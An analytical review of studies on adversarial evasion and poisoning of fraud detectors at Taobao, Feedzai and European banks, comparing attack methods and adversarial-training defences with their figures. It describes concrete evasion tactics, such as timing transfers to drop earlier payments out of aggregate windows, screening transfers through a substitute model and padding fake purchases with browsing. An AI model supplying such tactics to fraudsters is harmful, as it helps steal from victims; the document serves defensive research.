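Sellers on Taobao commit fraud by paying for fake purchases and visits that make an item look popular and push it up the rankings. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, attacked the neural network that Taobao used to detect such purchases. Buyers cannot change some of its inputs, such as suspicion scores based on past records. Other inputs count the buyer's interactions with each category of goods over the past month, such as adding an item to the basket. Anyone can raise these counts by browsing.

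PGD does not suit such data, because nobody can add a tenth of a visit. Most of the counts are also zero, so raising every one of them by even a single visit would create a very strange shopper. Guo and colleagues therefore let the attacker add only whole interactions and limited the total, usually to between 10 and 30. Their fast attack uses the gradient of the fraud score f to choose one category at a time:

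i = argminⱼ ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ, then xᵢ ← xᵢ + 1

The attack adds one interaction in the category where the score should fall fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats. It stops when it has used up the budget or no addition looks useful.

A second version limits the Euclidean length of the change and divides the expected fall in the score by the increase in length. If the attacker has added three interactions in one category, a fourth increases the length from 3 to 4, while a first interaction in another category increases it only to √10 (about 3.16). This version therefore tends to spread additions across categories. With a limit of 6, it can add six interactions in one category or one in each of 36 categories.

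The detector's scaling also makes new categories attractive to an attacker. It converts a count x to log(x + 1)/log M, where M is the largest count in the training data. If M is 1,000, the first interaction in a category raises the input by 0.100, and the 101st raises it by only 0.0014. This may be why frauds with no recorded interactions became much easier to disguise as the number of additions grew. With 10 additions, the strongest search got 19.3% of them past the detector, compared with 28.7% of frauds that had some history. With 30 additions, it got 97.8% of those without history past the detector and 66.4% of those with some.

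For adversarial training, Guo and colleagues added an altered copy of each fraud in a training batch and kept its fraud label. They made the copies with the fast attack, which takes about a tenth of a second per record, and tested the result with slower attacks that take up to about 160 seconds. One of these searches by adding interactions, taking back earlier additions and swapping one for another, and needs only the model's score. Another allows fractional additions at first and rounds them at the end. The table gives the lowest average precision, which is essentially PR-AUC, that any attack achieved:

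| Attacker's limit | Original detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| 10 added interactions | 0.726 | 0.879 |
| 20 added interactions | 0.434 | 0.876 |
| 30 added interactions | 0.238 | 0.875 |
| 50 added interactions | not tested | 0.859 |
| Euclidean length of 6 | 0.205 | 0.875 |

About one in 31 test transactions was fraudulent, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.03. The original detector was trained with a penalty on squared weights, which evidently did not make it robust.

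The training altered only frauds, so the model could have learned to recognise the alteration, as the Lending Club models in the grid by Niewzwaag and colleagues seem to have done. Several attacks did raise average precision slightly above its clean value, in one case to 0.902. The search attack is a better test because it accepts only changes that lower the fraud score. Under this attack, average precision was between 0.873 and 0.880, always just below the clean value, as one would expect if Guo and colleagues ran it directly on the retrained model, though they do not say explicitly that they did.

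The defence lowered average precision on unaltered data by only 0.002. Guo and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold Taobao would use, so its effect on honest buyers is unknown. They also don't report results for a detector without the interaction counts. The counts look informative, since 66.8% of the frauds had no interactions, compared with 3.9% of genuine purchases. But if a detector without them scored close to 0.89, Taobao could have removed the weakness without adversarial training.

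Guo and colleagues report that Taobao has trained its live detector with this method since the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2018. The method was therefore practical enough for a very large platform, but they give no figures on fraud before and after the change.

### Carrying a changed payment through the aggregates

On Taobao, the attacker can change the counts directly by browsing, but in a card-fraud model, changing one field of a payment means recalculating dozens of aggregates. Melo, Romano and colleagues built this recalculation into adversarial training at Feedzai (*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, 2023).

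Suppose a fraudulent payment of 100 euros brings a card's total for the past hour to 1,200 euros, over 12 payments. An attack on the model's inputs could halve the amount and leave the total at 1,200 euros, or cut the total to 300 euros, but changing the payment itself could not produce either record. If the fraudster pays 50 euros instead, the total becomes 1,150 euros, the average payment falls from 100 to 95.83 euros, and the ratio of this payment to the average falls from 1.00 to 0.52, so a realistic attack has to change all of these inputs together.

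The training loop works as follows, with invented scores for the same payment:

1. Melo and colleagues train an ordinary model of boosted trees on unaltered data. It gives the payment a fraud score of 0.80, and the threshold is 0.60.
2. The attack tries many values for each raw field, recalculates the aggregates each time and keeps the one change that lowers the score most. Here it delays the payment by two hours. The 11 earlier payments drop out of the one-hour window, so the total becomes 100 euros and the score falls to 0.66.
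3. The attack searches again from the changed payment. It lowers the amount to 50 euros, the total follows, and the score falls to 0.58, below the threshold.
4. The altered payment replaces the original in the training data and keeps its fraud label. In the final set-up, the attack does this to 5% of the frauds.
5. Training adds more trees until performance on the validation data stops improving.
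6. The attack runs against the updated model on every fraud in the validation data. The loop returns to the second step until the score under attack stops rising.

The search uses the model's scores and needs no gradient, so it works on trees.

When an attack changes a payment's amount, the aggregates are easy to update by subtracting the old value from a total and adding the new one. Changing the payment's time is harder, because different earlier payments then count towards the aggregates. For aggregates over many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value for the new hour. For aggregates over few payments, such as a single card's, they trained separate models to predict the new value. They dropped the aggregates that these models predicted badly, which did not noticeably harm the fraud model. If some of the remaining estimates are wrong,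 the attack may find records that no real payment could produce. Recalculating the aggregates exactly for a sample of successful attacks would show how often this happens.

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts, then assigned costs in points to the attacker's changes. A false location is 4 points, a changed amount up to 26, a new card number 33 and a completely different card 49. The highest-cost changes together total 100 points. They call the values illustrative, and some look odd. For example, a one-second delay is about 6 points, more than a false location, because the points for a delay grow with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds, up to 18 for a week.

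The data came from a payment-processing network and included about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The model trained on ten weeks of payments, and the final test used six later weeks. Performance was the average share of frauds caught at false-positive rates between 0 and 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42, compared with the 0.005 expected from random guessing.

Moderate attacks lowered the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, with the largest loss in the models trained against the most aggressive attacks. The score measures the share of fraud caught while false alarms are held at or below 1%, so a 7% loss on a score of 0.42 means catching about three fewer frauds in every hundred.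 Melo and colleagues do not convert this loss into extra false alarms.

Whether the defence is worth this loss of performance depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the defended model performs equally well with and without an attack, while the ordinary model performs 30% worse on attacked frauds. With a 4% loss, the defence is then worthwhile only if more than 13% of frauds involve an attack (4 divided by 30). With a 7% loss, the threshold is 23%. It would be higher if attacks also weakened the defended model, and much lower if attacks were so aggressive that the ordinary model caught almost nothing.

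The attacks did not include splitting a payment. A fraudster who splits the 100-euro payment into two payments of 50 euros within the hour adds a new record. The first payment has a total of 1,150 euros over 12 payments, and the second has 1,200 euros over 13. The second payment's aggregates depend on the first, and an alert on either could stop the fraud. The loop changes one existing payment at a time, so it would have to alter whole sequences of payments to cover splitting.

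### Evading a bank's detector with a substitute model

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues in Milan modelled a fraudster who makes several transfers from the same account. They assumed that malware on the customer's device had revealed a month of transfers and also let the fraudster make new ones. In the black-box test, the fraudster knew nothing about the bank's detector but had an old set of bank transfers, and trained a random forest on them as a substitute for the detector.

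The attack, which uses no gradient, fixes the amount in advance and proposes times at which the aggregates are likely to look normal, such as just after an earlier payment has dropped out of a one-day window. It calculates the aggregates for each proposed transfer, runs the substitute on it and submits only the transfers that the substitute accepts.

The customers' transfers were real, but experts had removed the frauds from the data, so Carminati and colleagues used synthetic frauds to train and test the detectors. In one pattern, a fraudster steals 10,000 euros in 24 transfers over a day. Each transfer is about 417 euros, but by the twelfth the daily total has reached 5,000 euros.

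The first results column in the table gives the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed. The other columns cover the black-box attack, in which the attacker aimed for either 20 transfers of 2,500 euros or 5 of 15,000 euros per victim. "Noticed" means the detector caught the attack on a victim.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Small transfers: missed | Small: noticed | Large transfers: missed | Large: noticed |
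|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The active-learning detector combines a random forest with a model of unusual transfers and feedback from analysts. The bank that supplied the data was using BankSealer. Its result is little evidence about evasion, because it also missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds. The random forest and XGBoost results are much clearer evidence that the attack did harm, because both models caught nearly all ordinary frauds but missed most of the attacker's transfers. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not exactly measure the attack's effect, because the two kinds of fraud differed.

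Small transfers gave most detectors more chances to catch an attack. The random forest missed 63% of these transfers but caught 93% of the attacks. A bank that freezes an account after the first alert can therefore limit its losses even if its detector misses most individual transfers.

Knowing which features the bank used did not help the attacker much. In the white-box test, the attacker had an exact copy of the detector and submitted only transfers the copy accepted, so every submitted transfer got through. The share of planned transfers the attacker could submit is therefore a more useful measure. For large transfers, it was 32.2% against the random forest and 96.7% against logistic regression.

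Carminati and colleagues also tried standard gradient-based attacks. These assumed an insider who could enter altered aggregates directly into the bank's system, which an ordinary fraudster cannot do. In one attack, 99.3% of the altered frauds fooled the neural network whose gradient was used to make them, but only 16.1% also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. A fraudster attacking an unknown detector would therefore have gained little from it. Fok and colleagues measured a much higher transfer rate, 94%, on card data, where the changes were very large.

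The 2020 study tested no defence against these attacks. The detectors flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect. Carminati and colleagues left the cost of false alarms to future work, so the table cannot show which detector would be cheapest to run.

### Training on disguised transfers

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, extended the attack to poisoning. The attacker first gets a fraudulent transfer past the detector, which is evasion. The bank then records the transfer as legitimate and includes it when it retrains the model, which it does every one or two weeks. This may make the model more likely to accept similar transfers, so the attacker gradually raises the amounts. Each simulation covered 30 victims over two months, and each victim was protected after the first detected fraud.

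The defence trains the detector on imitation frauds made from real customers' transfers. It leaves the amount and time unchanged, since a careful fraudster would match these to the victim's habits, and changes details such as the recipient's account, the internet address and the session. It labels the results as fraud and keeps only those the current detector misses. It then replaces the original transfers with these examples and retrains the detector. The method needs no gradient, so it works with any kind of model.

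The next table shows the money stolen with this defence, averaged over three attack strategies, and the change from the same detector without it.

| Detector | Attacker without knowledge | Change | Attacker with full knowledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €1,330 | −99% | €102,420 | −76% |
| Random forest | €3,836 | −93% | €89,213 | −70% |
| Support vector machine | €24,991 | −91% | €246,774 | −73% |
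| Active learning | €49,463 | −6% | €206,770 | −24% |
| Logistic regression | €62,960 | −75% | €294,690 | −56% |
| Neural network | €113,868 | −57% | €326,453 | −35% |

These sums reflect both the first evasion and the poisoning that follows, so they don't directly measure protection against evasion. The defence seems to work mainly by stopping the first transfers. Once an attacker got through, losses often grew as fast as without the defence, or faster. In one test of the support vector machine, the defence raised the average weekly increase in stolen money from 105% to 204%, but the total stolen fell by 91% because there were fewer victims.

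The defence increased false alarms by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the model. These are relative increases on rates that were already high. XGBoost, for example, flagged 5.03% of legitimate transfers before the defence. At a bank with 100,000 transfers, 1,000 of them fraudulent, that would be about 4,980 false alarms. From that starting point, the smallest increase would add about 670 and the largest about 4,100. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank could inspect about 1% of all transfers, which would be 1,000 at this bank.

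The training examples predictably cause some extra false alarms, because a genuine payment to someone new from a new device, at a usual hour and for a usual amount, looks very much like an imitation fraud. To check how much of the protection comes simply from flagging more transfers, a bank could lower the ordinary model's threshold until it causes as many false alarms as the defended one, then attack both.

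The imitation frauds also resemble the simulated attack quite closely, because both involve a fraudster using stolen credentials on another device. If malware instead redirects a transfer from the customer's own device, the IP address and session stay the same, so some of the differences the defended model has learned to detect are missing. Paladini and colleagues include this kind of fraud among their ordinary synthetic frauds, but their adaptive attacker does not use it.

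They also compared their method with standard adversarial training of the neural network, using FGSM. The money stolen rose by 13% when the attacker had no knowledge, but fell by 4% with partial knowledge and 6% with full knowledge. Each simulation chose victims at random, and Paladini and colleagues attribute similar swings in their anomaly-detection results to that choice, so these differences are too small to show benefit or harm. FGSM changes the aggregates directly, whereas the attacker creates whole transfers, so this training may have prepared the network for the wrong changes.

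The neural network had a dropout rate of 0.30 but still lost more money than most of the other detectors. The network in the 2020 study had a weight penalty but missed at least 85% of the attacker's transfers in the black-box tests. Neither study trained the same network without regularisation, so these results show only that dropout and weight penalties were not enough.

### What fraudsters have been seen to do

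The clearest example of a real evasion tool in this work is code from a mobile app that a Taobao fraud service used. The script scrolls and browses like a person, and sometimes visits items from chosen categories before returning to the list. According to Taobao's experts, such services can generate about 200,000 visits a day and promote more than 1,000 items. The fraudsters had clearly worked out that a purchase with no browsing looks suspicious. Nothing in the description of the script suggests that they had a copy of the model or calculated a gradient.

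The script's random browsing is more like a control experiment than like the strongest attacks. Guo and colleagues found that random additions hardly affected the detector. The script's choice of categories may make it more effective than random additions, but Guo and colleagues do not report how many of its purchases escaped detection. Two thirds of the recorded frauds had no interactions, so most of the fake purchases that Taobao identified did not use even this simple disguise. Frauds that Taobao missed would not be labelled as fraud in the data, and they could well be better disguised.

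The fraud experts Melo and colleagues interviewed described a similar mix of simple methods. Fraudsters change amounts, wait, hide their location and switch to another stolen card when a bank blocks the first. Switching cards resets the card's history at once and was among the most effective changes in the simulations.

These observations support the argument that real attackers do not compute gradients, at least for the methods described. One practical reason is that a fraudster rarely has the bank's model, and Carminati and colleagues think a suitable set of bank transfers for training a substitute is very hard to obtain. Even with such a dataset, their attacker had at least a 66% chance of being caught by the random forest unless he had full knowledge of it. They also point out that a detected attack can lead to prosecution. Lunghi and colleagues note that card fraudsters also get little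 reliable feedback.

Simulated searches usually ignore these limits. The random search at Feedzai made 500 attempts per payment, and the more effective greedy search used the model's exact score every time. A fraudster who learns only whether a payment was accepted or refused would find far fewer successful changes with the same stolen card. The simulated figures are therefore better read as estimates of the damage a well-informed attacker could do than as forecasts of losses.

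However, fraudsters don't need gradients to evade a model. The search attack on Taobao used only the model's scores and did more damage than the fast gradient attack. The simulated fraudster of Lunghi and colleagues learned from acceptances and refusals alone. Cartella and colleagues' test on a live system shows that a transferred attack can work too, but they had the system's training data, so their test is not evidence that criminals do the same.

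A gradient can still help the defender. Taobao used one to generate training examples quickly, and the resulting model also withstood a search that used no gradient. The examples worked because they consisted of actions a fraud service could carry out. Paladini and colleagues' FGSM examples did not have to correspond to any possible transfer, and training on them brought no clear benefit. A bank choosing a training attack should therefore care more about which changes the attack allows than about how it finds them.

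Melo and colleagues suggest a test that would provide better evidence from practice. A bank could take a period in which fraudsters are known to have changed their methods, train one model ordinarily and one adversarially on data from before the change, and compare how well they detect the frauds that followed. This would not require a simulated attacker. The bank would have to set both models to the same false-alarm rate and include frauds that customers reported later, since otherwise it would miss those that evaded its old detector.
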